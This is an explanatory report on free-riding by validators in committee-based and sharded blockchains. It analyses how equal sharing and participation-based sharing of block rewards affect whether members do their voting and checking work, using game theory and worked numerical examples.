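# Free-riding in blockchain committees, and how reward-sharing rules change what members do

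## Committee-based blockchains, their costs and their rewards

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, such as payments, that many independent computers keep in identical copies without a central operator. The computers group new transactions into blocks. Each block contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the block before it, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the links that follow. In many blockchains, participants now agree on the next block by voting. In these systems, a validator is a participant whose duty is to check and vote on blocks, and a committee is the group of validators that must agree on one block or one part of a block.

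Validators bear costs for this work and are rewarded for it, usually with newly issued currency plus users' transaction fees. However, a block needs only some of the committee's votes, so a member can often skip the work and still share the reward for what others did. Economists call this free-riding. Whether a member gains from it depends on how the chain divides the reward.

### From mining to voting

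Bitcoin, the first blockchain, works without votes. Its participants, the miners, race to solve a computational puzzle (proof of work). About every ten minutes, the winner issues the next block, and the others accept it by building on top of it. Nobody needs a list of participants, which suits a network that anyone may join. But this design limits speed. Luu, Narayanan and colleagues (2016), in *A Secure Sharding Protocol For Open Blockchains*, put Bitcoin's capacity at seven transactions a second at most, however much computing power the miners add, compared with 1,200 to 56,000 for MasterCard and Visa.

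Voting is the older way for computers to agree. In a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol, participants exchange votes until enough of them back the same value, and the outcome is sound even if some of them crash or lie. Luu and colleagues give two reasons why open networks did not use such protocols. The protocols require a known set of participants, and the number of messages grows at least with the square of the group's size, so a few hundred voters already strain the network. Small committees reduce the number of messages. When participants are not known in advance, a chain can require each validator to solve a puzzle or lock up a deposit of the chain's own currency, called the stake. An attacker then has to do this for every member it invents.

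Ethereum moved from mining to proof of stake on September 15, 2022, and cut its energy use by about 99.95%, according to ethereum.org's *Paris (The Merge)*. The chain now also has a complete list of validators, so it can establish that a majority has voted for a block and treat the block as final, as Benjamin Edgington explains in eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical guide to Ethereum. Under mining, a block only becomes harder to displace as more blocks are added after it.

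### One round of voting

Tendermint, a voting protocol from 2014 that many current chains run, follows the usual sequence in each round. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026), a survey of the protocol and its offshoots, describes that sequence in detail. The quorum, the number of votes a block needs for acceptance, must be more than two-thirds of the total. In a committee of 100 members with equal voting power, that is 67 votes.

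One member, chosen by a fixed rotation, proposes a block and broadcasts it. Every other member checks whether the block is valid and, if so, broadcasts a first vote, the prevote. A member that sees 67 prevotes for the block broadcasts a second vote, the precommit, which amounts to a promise to accept the block. Each member counts the votes itself and adds the block to its copy of the chain once it has counted 67 precommits. If too few votes arrive in time, the members start another round with another proposer.

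The quorum is 67 of 100 votes because crashed or hostile members are assumed to hold less than a third. Any two groups of 67 share at least 34 members, and at most 33 members are faulty, so at least one non-faulty member belongs to both groups. That member precommits only once per round, so two rival blocks cannot both reach the quorum in the same round. If 33 members are faulty, the other 67 are just enough to pass a block by themselves.

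The proposer of each block includes the precommits that finalized the previous block. In Tendermint's original design, the validators whose precommits are included share the previous block's transaction fees in proportion to their voting power, though each chain built on the protocol may set its own rule.

### Many committees in parallel

With a single committee, every validator still processes every transaction. Sharding splits the transactions into separate parts, called shards, each with its own committee, so adding validators adds capacity. Luu and colleagues introduced sharding to open blockchains with Elastico, a protocol that runs in epochs of five steps each.

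1. Committee formation. Every would-be validator solves a puzzle that combines its public key, its network address and a random string from the previous epoch. The solution serves as its identity, and the last few bits of the solution determine its committee.
2. Overlay setup. Members have to find one another. The earliest validators to solve the puzzle act as a directory: later arrivals report to them, and they send each committee its membership list. This spares everyone from broadcasting to everyone.
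3. Agreement inside the committee. The members run a Byzantine voting protocol such as PBFT (Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance) on their own shard. They send the result to a final committee with signatures from more than half of the members, at least c/2 + 1 in a committee of size c.
4. Final committee. Its members verify the signatures, merge the shards into one block, agree on that block by the same voting protocol and broadcast it.
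5. Fresh randomness. Each member of the final committee picks a random string, publishes a fingerprint of it, and reveals the string only after the committee has fixed the set of fingerprints. Validators combine the strings to seed the next epoch's puzzles, which keeps anyone from solving them in advance.

In a simulated network, Elastico produced 13.5 times as many blocks per epoch with 1,600 validators as with 100. But it divided only the processing, so every validator still kept a full copy of the ledger (Wang, Wu and Tasca, 2025, *Investigating Sharding Advancements, Methodologies, and Adoption Potential in Hedera*).

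How large must a committee be? Elastico assumes an attacker with a quarter of all computing power and wants the attacker's members to stay below a third of every committee. If the designers accept one failure in about a million epochs, that takes roughly 600 members. Ethereum guards a more lenient line. If an attacker controls a share p of all validators, the chance that it gets at least k of n randomly drawn seats is

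Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) counts the ways to choose i members out of n. With p = 1/3 and a target of two-thirds of the seats, 109 members push this below one in a trillion. Ethereum's designers settled on a minimum of 128, for which eth2book gives a chance of about 5.6 in a quadrillion.

As of 2026, the Cosmos Hub, Osmosis, Celestia and the dYdX Chain all run Tendermint or a descendant of it, with one voting body for the whole chain. Ethereum reshuffles its validators into committees every 6.4 minutes, but those committees vote on a single chain. Its roadmap no longer includes shard chains, according to ethereum.org's *Danksharding*. NEAR shards both its computation and its stored data, and went from six to nine shards in late 2025, according to Nansen's *NEAR Protocol Q2 2026 Report* (2026).

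### What a seat costs and what the work costs

Elastico's five steps include no rule for paying anyone. *Building Blocks of Sharding Blockchain Systems* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) later listed a "motivation mechanism" among the seven components of a sharded chain, but the early designs did not specify one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Shard-Based Permissionless Blockchains* (Manshaei, Jadliwala and colleagues, 2018) addressed this gap, starting by classifying the costs.

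The mandatory cost is the cost of getting a seat. In Elastico it covers the first two steps and consists mostly of the puzzle; on a chain with stake, the locked deposit takes the puzzle's place. The optional cost is the cost of the work that a seated member can skip, here steps three to five. Manshaei and colleagues write it as

c_o = c_f + x · c_v

where c_f is a fixed cost for taking part in the voting protocol, x is the number of transactions the member checks and c_v is the cost of checking one. Suppose the seat costs 5, c_f is 1, and the member has 200 transactions to check at 0.01 each. The optional cost is then 1 + 2 = 3 and the total is 8. When the member decides whether to work, the 5 is gone either way. Only the 3 bears on that decision, although the reward has to cover all 8 in the long run or validators will stop enrolling.

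A member cooperates by doing the assigned work and defects by staying enrolled but skipping it. The optional cost covers two kinds of work, voting and checking, that a reward rule has to treat very differently. Votes are signed messages that other members can see and record. Checking happens on the member's own machine, and other members see only the resulting vote, which can be cast without checking. In the example, a silent member saves 3 and does not appear in the record. A member that signs without checking saves 2, and its record looks the same as that of a member that did all the work.

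Tendermint's record of votes can be incomplete because the next proposer chooses which precommits to include, as long as they exceed two-thirds of the voting power. A member can therefore look absent if it voted late or the proposer left out its vote.

### How fault tolerance makes room for shirking

A committee of 100 with a quorum of 67 keeps working with 33 members silent. Its designers include this margin to tolerate broken machines and adversaries, members who want to disrupt the chain even at a loss to themselves. Opportunistic members, who maximise reward minus cost, can also stay silent to save money. If 20 of them do, the committee can tolerate only 13 further failures, rather than the 33 assumed in the security analysis.

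Signing without verifying does a different kind of damage, because a signature no longer shows that the signer checked the shard. Elastico requires 301 signatures from a committee of 600 because, with conflicting membership lists, up to 300 hostile identities might have joined. The extra signature guarantees that at least one honest member has verified the shard, but only if honest members follow the protocol exactly. The guarantee fails if an otherwise honest member signs without verifying to avoid c_v.

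The slack also depends on which quorum one counts. Elastico's final committee requires signatures from more than half of a committee's members, while PBFT needs about two-thirds of the members to reach agreement. Manshaei and colleagues use half to describe when an epoch fails and two-thirds in their game. In a committee of 600, these thresholds are 301 and 400 members. If 250 members are silent, the remaining 350 could supply enough signatures but could not agree on what to sign. A committee has to meet both thresholds, so it should be designed for the higher one.

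### Linear and threshold public goods

Whether a member uses the slack depends on what it expects the others to do. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Such an equilibrium can be bad for everyone. In a social dilemma, each player gains by defecting, although all would be better off if all cooperated.

The textbook social dilemma for a group is the linear public goods game. Ten people each decide whether to put 10 coins into a pot, which the organiser triples and splits equally among all ten, whether or not they contributed. Each contribution returns 3 coins to the person who made it, a loss of 7 regardless of what the others do. If all ten contribute, each gains 20 coins, but someone who holds back while the other nine contribute gains 27. The only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, and then everyone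 gains 0. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is above 1 and below the number of people. With a multiplier of 11, a contribution of 10 coins would return 11 to the person who made it.

A committee's block is a threshold public good, a shared benefit that appears only if at least a set number of people contribute. Suppose a committee of ten has a quorum of seven. An accepted block earns 50, which the chain splits equally among all ten members whether or not they worked (equal sharing), so each gets 5. Members have already paid for their seats, and each chooses whether to work at an additional cost of 2. A member's payoff then depends on how many of the other nine work.

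| Other members who cooperate | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | −2 | 0 |
| exactly 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 or more | 3 | 5 |

In the middle row the member is pivotal, meaning its choice decides the outcome. Working costs 2 and brings in 5 that would not otherwise exist, so defecting is a mistake, which it never is in the linear game. In the other two rows, working only adds to the member's own costs.

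This gives two kinds of equilibrium. In the first, nobody cooperates, because a member who worked alone would lose 2. In the second, exactly seven cooperate. Each of the seven is needed to produce the block, so none of them stops, and the other three already receive 5 without working, so they have no reason to join. Manshaei and colleagues found the same pattern in their sharding game. No other number of cooperators is an equilibrium. With eight, nine or ten, any one of them could stop and raise their payoff from 3 to 5. With one to six, no block is produced, so each worker loses 2 and would do better by stopping.

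The equilibrium with seven workers is fragile in practice. There are 120 ways to pick seven members out of ten, each of the seven would rather be one of the three who don't work, and one machine failure loses the block. Members also choose without seeing each other's choices. Working changes a member's expected payoff by 5 times the probability that it is pivotal, minus 2, so with these numbers it should work only if it thinks that probability is above 40%.

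## Modelling the committee as a game and solving it under equal sharing

The ten-member committee worked alone for a fixed prize, and its members had already paid for their seats. On a sharded chain, many committees work at once, the prize grows with the number of transactions, and validators have to decide whether a seat is worth buying. Manshaei and colleagues modelled the many committees and the growing prize in one game and solved it under equal sharing. They concluded that equal sharing cannot secure cooperation, which is correct, though partly for reasons other than the ones they gave.

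### The game

N validators already hold seats, spread evenly over k shards, so each shard has n = N/k members. They play a static game, in which everyone chooses once and at the same time. Each member either cooperates by doing all of the optional work or defects by doing none of it, so the model has no option of voting without checking. Members have the same computing power, do not collude and do not want to harm the chain.

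A shard produces a result if at least τ of its members cooperate, where τ is the quorum (two-thirds of n for Elastico). The chain adds a block only if every shard produces a result. Much of the analysis depends on this all-or-nothing rule, which Manshaei and colleagues adopted because the sharding proposals of the time did not explain what happens when one shard fails.

A finished block earns a fixed block reward, BR, plus a fee r for every transaction the shards accepted. Equal sharing splits the total over all N members rather than shard by shard, so members of different shards are in the same game. If shard j accepts |yⱼ| transactions, each member's share is

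s = (BR + r · Σⱼ |yⱼ|) / N

and the payoffs are

cooperator: s − (c_m + c_f + x · c_v)

defector: s − c_m

Here c_m is the mandatory cost, and the last two terms in the bracket are the optional cost, c_o, as before. If there is no block, s is zero in both lines. Defecting always saves c_o, so a member has a reason to cooperate only if its own work decides whether there is a block.

One of the paper's simulations has 3,000 members in 30 shards of 100, a block reward of 1,000, a mandatory cost of 10, a fixed cost of 6, and, per transaction, a fee of 0.1 and a checking cost of 0.0005. Manshaei and colleagues chose these values to show trends, and they may not resemble any real network. With 15,000 transactions in each shard, the total reward is 1,000 + 45,000 = 46,000, or 15.33 per member. The optional cost is 6 + 7.5 = 13.5 per member, which brings the full cost of cooperating to 23.5. If everyone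 cooperates, each member ends up with 15.33 − 23.5 = −8.17. If everyone defects, each gets −10. A lone defector among 2,999 cooperators gets 15.33 − 10 = +5.33.

### All, none, or exactly a quorum

Universal defection is an equilibrium. If one member switches to cooperating, its payoff drops from −10 to −23.5, because it takes on a cost of 13.5 and earns no reward. Its shard has only one of the 67 workers it needs, and the other 29 shards have none.

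Universal cooperation is not an equilibrium when the quorum is smaller than the committee. If one member defects, its shard still has 99 workers, so the block is produced and the member collects 15.33 as before. Its payoff rises by the 13.5 it saved. With a quorum of 100 out of 100, a single defection would prevent the block, and no member would gain by defecting as long as its share exceeded the optional cost. But a committee with that quorum would also stop whenever one machine failed, so a fault-tolerant protocol cannot use it.

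That leaves the cases in which some members work and others do not. As in the ten-member committee, an equilibrium needs exactly the threshold number of workers, which is 67 in each shard. If any shard falls short, every worker in the network loses its reward, so all 30 shards need their 67. That makes 2,010 workers, while the other 990 members collect the same share without working. Manshaei and colleagues state that partial cooperation is an equilibrium if and only if every shard has exactly τ cooperators.

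For a single member, when all the other shards have their quorum, the choice looks like this.

| Other cooperators in its shard | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 65 or fewer | −23.50 | −10.00 |
| exactly 66 | −8.17 | −10.00 |
| 67 or more | −8.17 | +5.33 |

### Why this is a threshold game

Both linear public goods games and threshold games have an equilibrium in which nobody contributes, so the all-defection equilibrium does not establish Manshaei and colleagues' claim that the game "reduces to a public goods game", meaning the linear kind. In the middle row of the table, cooperating beats defecting by 1.83, which never happens in the linear game.

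*Generalized Social Dilemmas* (Broom, Pattni and Rychtář, 2018) calls a game a social dilemma if defectors always do better than cooperators in the same group and a member who switches from cooperation to defection always raises its own payoff. If these conditions hold only in some situations, the game is a relaxed social dilemma. One of the games the paper classifies, the Fixed Stag Hunt, splits a fixed prize equally if a minimum number of members contribute, which is equal sharing with a single shard. In that game, a contributor gains by defecting unless its contribution is needed to reach the minimum and its share is larger than its cost. The ten-member committee, with a share of 5 and a cost of 2, is therefore a relaxed social dilemma.

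In a linear game, only a change in payoffs can get members to work. Telling them what the others are doing cannot help, because each would defect anyway. In a threshold game, a member that knows it is one of exactly 67 workers will work under the existing payoffs. Later sections cover ways to use this to escape universal defection.

The threshold also changes the outcome a designer should aim for. In the linear game, the group does best when everyone contributes. Here, universal cooperation costs the network 3,000 × 13.5 = 40,500 per block, while a quorum in every shard costs 27,135. The difference of 13,365 is 29% of the block's total earnings.

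Some spare workers are still worth having, because machines fail. Suppose each worker drops out of an epoch with probability 0.1%. With exactly 67 workers per shard, all 2,010 have to stay up, which happens in only 13% of epochs. A worker would then expect to earn about 2 from the block at a cost of 13.5, so the equilibrium no longer holds. With 70 workers per shard, the block fails in fewer than one epoch in 30,000, at an extra cost of only 1,215. The group therefore does best with slightly more workers than the quorum. But at 70, a given worker decides the outcome only if exactly three of the other 69 in the shard fail, which happens about once in 20,000 epochs, too rarely to justify the 13.5 cost of working.

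### Two conditions that the quorum equilibrium needs

Having exactly 67 workers in each shard is not always an equilibrium, even with perfect machines. A worker that stops loses its share s and saves the optional cost c_o, so it keeps working only if s is at least c_o. Manshaei and colleagues do not state this condition, and it fails for some of the transaction numbers they simulate. With y transactions in each shard, the share is 0.33 + 0.001y and the optional cost is 6 + 0.0005y, so the condition holds only when y is at least about 11,333.

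| Transactions per shard | Share | Optional cost | Payoff if all cooperate | Payoff of an idle member when there is a block | Average payoff with 67 workers per shard | Is that an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5.33 | 8.50 | −13.17 | −4.67 | −10.36 | no |
| 10,000 | 10.33 | 11.00 | −10.67 | +0.33 | −7.04 | no |
| 15,000 | 15.33 | 13.50 | −8.17 | +5.33 | −3.71 | yes |
| 20,000 | 20.33 | 16.00 | −5.67 | +10.33 | −0.39 | yes |
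| 40,000 | 40.33 | 26.00 | +4.33 | +30.33 | +12.91 | yes |

Universal cooperation starts to beat universal defection, which pays −10 in every row, at the same 11,333 transactions. A block made by quorums alone benefits the group from roughly 5,500 transactions, because only two-thirds of the members bear the cost. Between about 5,500 and 11,333 transactions, the members would therefore gain on average from a block that no worker has a reason to help produce. At 10,000, for example, each of the 2,010 workers would be 0.67 worse off than if it had stopped, and each of the 990 idle members would be 10.33 better off than without a block.

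The other condition is the all-or-nothing rule. If the chain instead appended a block without the failed shard's transactions, a worker who stopped and left its shard with 66 workers would cost the network 1,500 in fees. Its own share of that loss would be only 1,500/3,000 = 0.5, and it would save 13.5 by stopping. Adding transactions would not make working worthwhile with the paper's parameters, because each accepted transaction brings a member 0.000033 in fees and costs 0.0005 to check. In their proof, Manshaei and colleagues first argue that a worker who stops will lose its shard's fees and so be worse off, and then add that the whole block may fail, but only the loss of the whole block is large enough to keep a worker from stopping.

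Letting the chain continue without a failed shard is the obvious way to make it robust, but under equal sharing this removes most of the incentive to complete a quorum. The all-or-nothing rule preserves that incentive but lets any one of 30 committees stop the whole network. Manshaei and colleagues list this as a limitation, since members who worked in a successful shard lose their reward when another shard fails. They propose that shards share the progress of their votes with one another.

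### Which equilibrium would members reach?

With 15,000 transactions there are two kinds of equilibrium, and workers prefer the one that produces a block, where their payoff is −8.17 rather than −10. That outcome is hard to reach because there are about 10⁷⁹⁴ ways to pick 67 workers in each of 30 shards, and every one is an equilibrium.

When contributions can be divided, players often have an obvious outcome to settle on. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) reports an experiment in which two people sort items for recycling and earn a benefit only if they recycle enough between them. Like the committee game, this game has many equilibria that exactly meet the threshold, but in only one do both people do the same amount, 42 items each. A committee member cannot cast part of a vote, so meeting the quorum exactly requires identical members to behave differently,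 and nothing in the game determines which of them vote.

Identical members might instead all work with the same probability p. De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, worked out when this can last, for populations of animals or people that form groups at random. In a group of n with threshold k, a member is pivotal when exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 cooperate, which has probability

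C(n − 1, k − 1) · pᵏ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

A member's chance of being pivotal is largest at p = (k − 1)/(n − 1). In the ten-member committee with a quorum of seven, the maximum is 27%. Working pays there only if the chance is at least 40%, so the only symmetric equilibrium is for everyone to defect.

If the prize doubled, making each share worth 10 instead of 5, the required chance would fall to 20%, which occurs at two values of p, about 54% and 78%. The lower value is a tipping point. If members work slightly more often than that, each gains by working, and if they work slightly less often, each gains by stopping. The higher value is stable, but the committee still misses its quorum about 16% of the time because the number of members who turn up varies.

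De Jaegher also found that the largest possible chance of being pivotal is high when the threshold is very low or very high, and lowest in between. For ten members, it is 26% at a quorum of five or six, 39% at nine and 100% at ten. A two-thirds quorum puts this chance close to its minimum. Raising the quorum gives each member more reason to work but leaves the committee less room for failures.

Members of large committees have much less incentive to pay the optional cost. With 100 members and a quorum of 67, a member's chance of being pivotal is at most 8.5%, so a share would have to be worth nearly 12 times the cost to justify paying it. With 30 such committees and the all-or-nothing rule, a member can be pivotal only if the other 29 committees also succeed. The chance is then at most about 0.7%, and the share would have to be almost 150 times the cost. In the paper's example, the share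 never reaches twice the cost, however many transactions there are.

This supports the pessimism of Manshaei and colleagues better than the analogy with the linear game does. In their simulations of equal sharing, every member defects in networks of 100 to 6,000 members, with block rewards from 1,000 to 10,000. The smallest network has a single shard, where a member's share would be 110 and its optional cost 16, so a worker in an exact quorum would gain 94 by staying. Universal defection is still the only equilibrium in which all 100 members behave alike, because any other would require a share about 12 times the cost, and the share is only about 7 times the cost.

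Economists at the Bank for International Settlements reached a similar view about ledgers run by a fixed list of approved validators. In the model of Auer, Monnet and Shin (2021), in *Permissioned Distributed Ledgers and the Governance of Money*, costly checking under a supermajority rule creates a public good that validators may leave to one another. The bank's summary of this research, *Distributed ledgers and the governance of money*, concludes that validators need rents, or pay beyond their costs, to overcome free-riding. Shin (2026), in *Tokenomics and blockchain fragmentation*, adds that the more validators depend on one another, the larger the necessary reward.

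### Whether anyone would buy a seat

The game begins after all N members have paid the mandatory cost. That is a fair way to study the decision to work, but it hides a problem with the all-defection equilibrium. A validator that expects everyone to defect expects to lose 10 by enrolling and get 0 by staying out. So 3,000 members could all end up defecting only if they misjudged one another when they enrolled.

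In *Blockchain Participation Games with Upfront Contribution Commitment*, Zhang (2026) makes enrolment part of the game. Each user chooses to abstain, to register only, or to register and commit to doing the work. Registering and working have separate costs, and the chain pays rewards only if the task succeeds. It is then never an equilibrium for everyone to register without working, because no rewards would be paid and each user could save the registration cost by leaving. Everyone abstaining is an equilibrium whenever the task needs at least two contributors. If the reward for being registered is large enough, some users may still register without working while others work. Zhang shows that this is always wasteful for the group, because removing the idle users would save their registration costs without changing the chance of success. In the sharding example, the 990 idle members spend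 9,900 per epoch on puzzles for seats they never use.

At 15,000 transactions, a validator would not enrol even if it expected the better equilibrium, in which the committee produces a block. Workers end up at −8.17 and idle members at +5.33, so a validator that does not know its role in advance, and has a 67% chance of having to work, expects −3.71. With the same chance of working, the expected payoff becomes positive at around 20,600 transactions per shard, but a worker covers its full costs only from about 31,300. Both thresholds are above 15,000, where the simulations stop.

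If some validators leave, the rest gain because fewer members share the fixed block reward. Broom and colleagues note the same feature in the Fixed Stag Hunt, where an extra contributor can leave the others worse off. If each remaining shard still receives 15,000 transactions, the average payoff turns positive only when the network has shrunk to two shards, or 200 members instead of 3,000. A designer who checks only whether members who have joined will work can therefore approve a reward rule that would leave most of the committee seats empty.

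How much this matters depends on how validators get their seats. Elastico requires a new puzzle every epoch, so validators must decide each time whether to enter. A stake deposit can last for many epochs and is eventually refunded, and its cost is mostly the return the owner could have earned elsewhere. When analysing a single block on a chain that uses deposits, it is more reasonable to treat the seat as already paid for.

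### One round or many, and whether to include adversaries

Validators vote on block after block, and a static game leaves out links between blocks, such as accumulated wealth. *Blockchain Monetary Policy, Strategic Participation, and the Dynamics of Decentralization* (Ferraioli, Penna and colleagues, 2025) models validators who decide each round whether to take part. Rewards add to their stake, and the currency's value depends on how widely the participants' stake is spread. Although these validators look only one round ahead, a rule that strongly favours the most capable validators and pays nearly everything to the winner can concentrate stake in very few hands over time. A one-round model would miss this, since each round may look fine by itself. Validators who take part have no optional cost to avoid, however, so the model is of little use for studying whether a seated member works.

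Whether a failed vote can be retried also matters. In the 2018 game, the committee loses the whole epoch's reward if it misses the quorum. *Rationals vs Byzantines in Consensus-based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2019) models a Tendermint-like protocol in which a failed vote leads to another round with another proposer. A missing vote then delays the reward, which gives members less reason to vote than the threat of losing it.

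Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues describe the sharding game as the closest earlier work. Their own game has a single committee, and its main addition is adversaries who may propose invalid blocks. Opportunistic members decide separately whether to pay to check a block and whether to pay to send a vote, and they incur a loss if the committee accepts an invalid block. That loss can give members a reason to work that is absent from the 2018 game. If too few members check, an invalid block may pass, so one member's check can change the outcome even when the committee has more votes than it needs.

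With adversaries, the committee can also fail by accepting invalid blocks. Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues find that this happens when the adversaries are at least as numerous as the quorum. When there are fewer, the committee accepts valid blocks in one equilibrium and never accepts a block in another, which also exists without adversaries. The 2018 model without adversaries is adequate for a first look at whether members will take part, but not for a chain where the main worry is members who sign without checking, because it treats checking and voting as one choice and contains no invalid blocks.

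### Whether to count the costs at all

Some models of committees with self-interested members omit the cost of working. In *CoBRA*, Avarikioti, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues (2025) design a voting protocol that stays secure when up to a third of the validators are adversaries and up to another third seek profit. They assume that the rewards for participating exceed both the cost of running a validator and the return forgone on the stake, so they treat these costs, including bandwidth, computing and signing votes, as negligible. They also assume that profit-seeking validators deviate from the protocol only if they strictly gain by doing so.

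With these assumptions, universal cooperation becomes an equilibrium of the sharding game under equal sharing. Manshaei and colleagues proved the opposite without them. When the optional cost is zero, a cooperator and a defector receive the same payoff in a successful epoch, so a member that deviates only for a strict gain will cooperate.

When rewards exceed costs, costs can be ignored in analysing a validator's decision to enrol, but not its decision to work. In the example with 40,000 transactions per shard, the reward of 40.33 exceeds the full cost of 36, so a validator that works makes a profit of 4.33 and has reason to enrol. If it defects while the others cooperate, it makes 30.33, which is 26 more. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) shows the same problem in a setting where only members who endorse a block receive the reward, which substantially exceeds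 the cost of checking the block. A member can still endorse a block without checking it, collect the reward and rely on others to reject bad blocks.

The simplification is reasonable for the question Avarikioti and colleagues ask, which is whether profit-seeking validators can be bribed into confirming two conflicting histories. The cost of a signature is tiny compared with the sums at stake in such an attack. They also report that in over 99% of the blocks they examined on Ethereum and Cosmos, more than five-sixths of the validators took part, so the cost of voting does not seem to keep many away there. However, participation figures count only signatures, so they don't show whether validators checked the blocks they signed.

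## Paying only the members who take part

Equal sharing fails because an idle member receives the same share as one that worked. Manshaei and colleagues propose a second rule that pays idle members nothing and divides the whole reward among the others. They call it fair sharing, but this report uses the term participation-based sharing because payment depends only on who took part.

### How the rule divides the reward

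The chain splits the block reward evenly across its k shards, and each shard keeps the fees from the transactions it contributed to the block. A shard's pot is therefore

pot = BR/k + r · |y|

where |y| is the number of transactions the shard accepted. The l members who cooperated divide the pot equally, so the payoffs are

cooperator: pot / l − (c_m + c_o)

defector: −c_m

The all-or-nothing rule still applies.

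The network from the equal-sharing example has 3,000 members in 30 shards, a block reward of 1,000, a fee of 0.1 per transaction, a fixed cost of 6 and a checking cost of 0.0005 per transaction. With 10,000 transactions in each shard, a shard's pot is 33.33 + 1,000 = 1,033.33, and each member's optional cost is 11. If 80 members of every shard cooperate, each of them receives 12.92 and ends up at −8.08 after paying 10 for its seat and 11 for its work, while idle members end up at −10. A cooperator that stopped would save 11 but lose 12.92, even though its shard would still have a quorum. Under equal sharing, it would save 11 and lose nothing.

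Everyone defecting is still an equilibrium, as it was under equal sharing, so Manshaei and colleagues say the game is still a social dilemma. It does not fit Broom and colleagues' definition, because here the 80 workers do better than the 20 idle members. The remaining problem is coordination. Each member has a reason to work if it expects enough others to work, but not so many that the pot runs out.

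### Two thresholds on the number of transactions

As before, a cooperator has no reason to stop as long as its share covers its optional cost. If the member's own list of transactions, x, matches the shard's result, y, the condition is

BR/(k·l) + r·|x|/l ≥ c_f + |x|·c_v

Each extra transaction brings the member r/l in fees and costs c_v to check. If r/l is larger than c_v, the member needs at least this many transactions:

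θ₁ = (c_f − BR/(k·l)) / (r/l − c_v)

The numerator is the part of the fixed cost that the block reward does not cover, and the denominator is the profit on each transaction. With 51 cooperators, θ₁ is 5.35/0.00146, or about 3,660 transactions. With 100 cooperators, it is 5.67/0.0005, or about 11,333, because each member gets a smaller share of every fee but still must check every transaction.

Messages travel at different speeds, so some members will hold a list that differs from the one the shard settles on. Such a member pays to check its own list but earns from the shard's. A longer list of its own only adds to its costs, so for this member the limit is a maximum:

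θ₂ = (BR/(k·l) + r·|y|/l − c_f) / c_v

With 80 cooperators and 10,000 accepted transactions, the threshold θ₂ is about 13,833. A member that checked 13,000 transactions, 3,000 of which were not accepted, would therefore still gain by cooperating. This assumes that the chain pays members whose lists did not match. In an actual voting protocol, a vote for a different list does not count towards the block, so the member would have to switch its vote to the shard's list and do the extra work of checking any transactions it had missed.

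Theorem 4 of the 2018 paper combines these limits. Under the theorem, a set of cooperators is an equilibrium if every shard has at least τ of them, members with matching lists have more than θ₁ transactions, and members with other lists have fewer than θ₂. These conditions ensure that no cooperator wants to leave, but an equilibrium also requires that no idle member wants to join. With 5,000 transactions and 55 cooperators, θ₁ is about 4,090, so the conditions hold. But a 56th worker would receive 9.52 for work that costs 8.50, so idle members would join. The proof handles this by taking the largest group that can sustain itself, but the theorem's statement omits that step.

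### How many members the pot can pay

For a designer, the more useful question is how many members will work at a given level of traffic. Rearranging the condition for matching lists gives

l* = pot / c_o, rounded down and capped at the committee size

Any additional worker would push everyone's share below the cost of the work.

| Transactions per shard | Pot | Optional cost | Members who would cooperate | Enough for a quorum of 51? | Enough for a quorum of 67? | Each cooperator's gain over idling |
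|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 333 | 7.50 | 44 | no | no | none |
| 5,000 | 533 | 8.50 | 62 | yes | no | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1,033 | 11.00 | 93 | yes | yes | 0.11 |
| 15,000 | 1,533 | 13.50 | 100 | yes | yes | 1.83 |

At 3,000 transactions, the pot can cover the costs of only 44 members, too few to produce a block even with a quorum of 51. If 51 worked, each would receive 6.54 for work that costs 7.50, so no one works. At 15,000 transactions, the pot can cover the costs of 113 members, so the whole committee works.

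Manshaei and colleagues use a quorum of about 51 in their simulations, although Elastico's voting protocol needs two-thirds. With a quorum of 67, cooperation also collapses at 5,000 transactions, because each of the 67 workers would receive 7.96 but have costs of 8.50. The lowest workable traffic rises from 3,660 to about 5,544 transactions per shard. At traffic between those two levels, requiring two-thirds instead of a simple majority stops the chain.

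Even so, participation-based sharing is a large improvement on equal sharing, which needed 11,333 transactions to sustain a quorum of 67. With 67 members working, each receives a sixty-seventh of the shard's average earnings, rather than the hundredth it received under equal sharing. The rule also produces more votes than the quorum needs, which equal sharing could not. At 10,000 transactions, 93 members work, 26 more than the quorum.

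### What the cooperators earn

Those spare votes use up nearly all of the reward that would otherwise be left over. At 10,000 transactions, the 93 cooperators each receive 11.11 for work that costs 11.00. After paying for their seats, they end up at −9.89, against −10 for the idle members. If only a quorum of 67 had worked, the shard would have spent 737 and had 296 left over, but with 93 workers it spends 1,023 and has 10 left over. A member whose costs were 2% higher than assumed would do better to stop.

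Participation-based sharing therefore does little to make seats worth taking. Until the whole committee is working, members roughly recover their optional cost and lose the mandatory cost. Once everyone is working, each member's share is the same as under equal sharing, so it covers both costs only from about 31,300 transactions per shard. At 15,000 transactions, the total reward covers both costs for only 65 members, so committees would shrink from 100 members to about 65 if validators could leave and traffic stayed the same.

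The formula fixes how many members cooperate but not which ones. Manshaei and colleagues call the result the unique cooperative equilibrium, but at 5,000 transactions any 62 of the 100 members could be the ones working. When traffic is high, this matters less than it did under equal sharing, because identical members can all behave alike. If each member works with a probability of 94% at 10,000 transactions, the expected share equals the cost of 11, and a shard practically never misses a quorum of 67. This outcome is stable because if members worked more often, shares would fall and some would stop.

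This does not work at 5,000 transactions, even with a quorum of 51. Members would have to work about 63% of the time for the share to match the cost. Each shard would then miss its quorum in roughly one epoch in 150, and all 30 shards would succeed in only about four epochs out of five. With that risk of going unpaid, working would lose members money on average. If members worked less often, each share would be larger but failures would be more frequent, so no probability of working above zero is an equilibrium.

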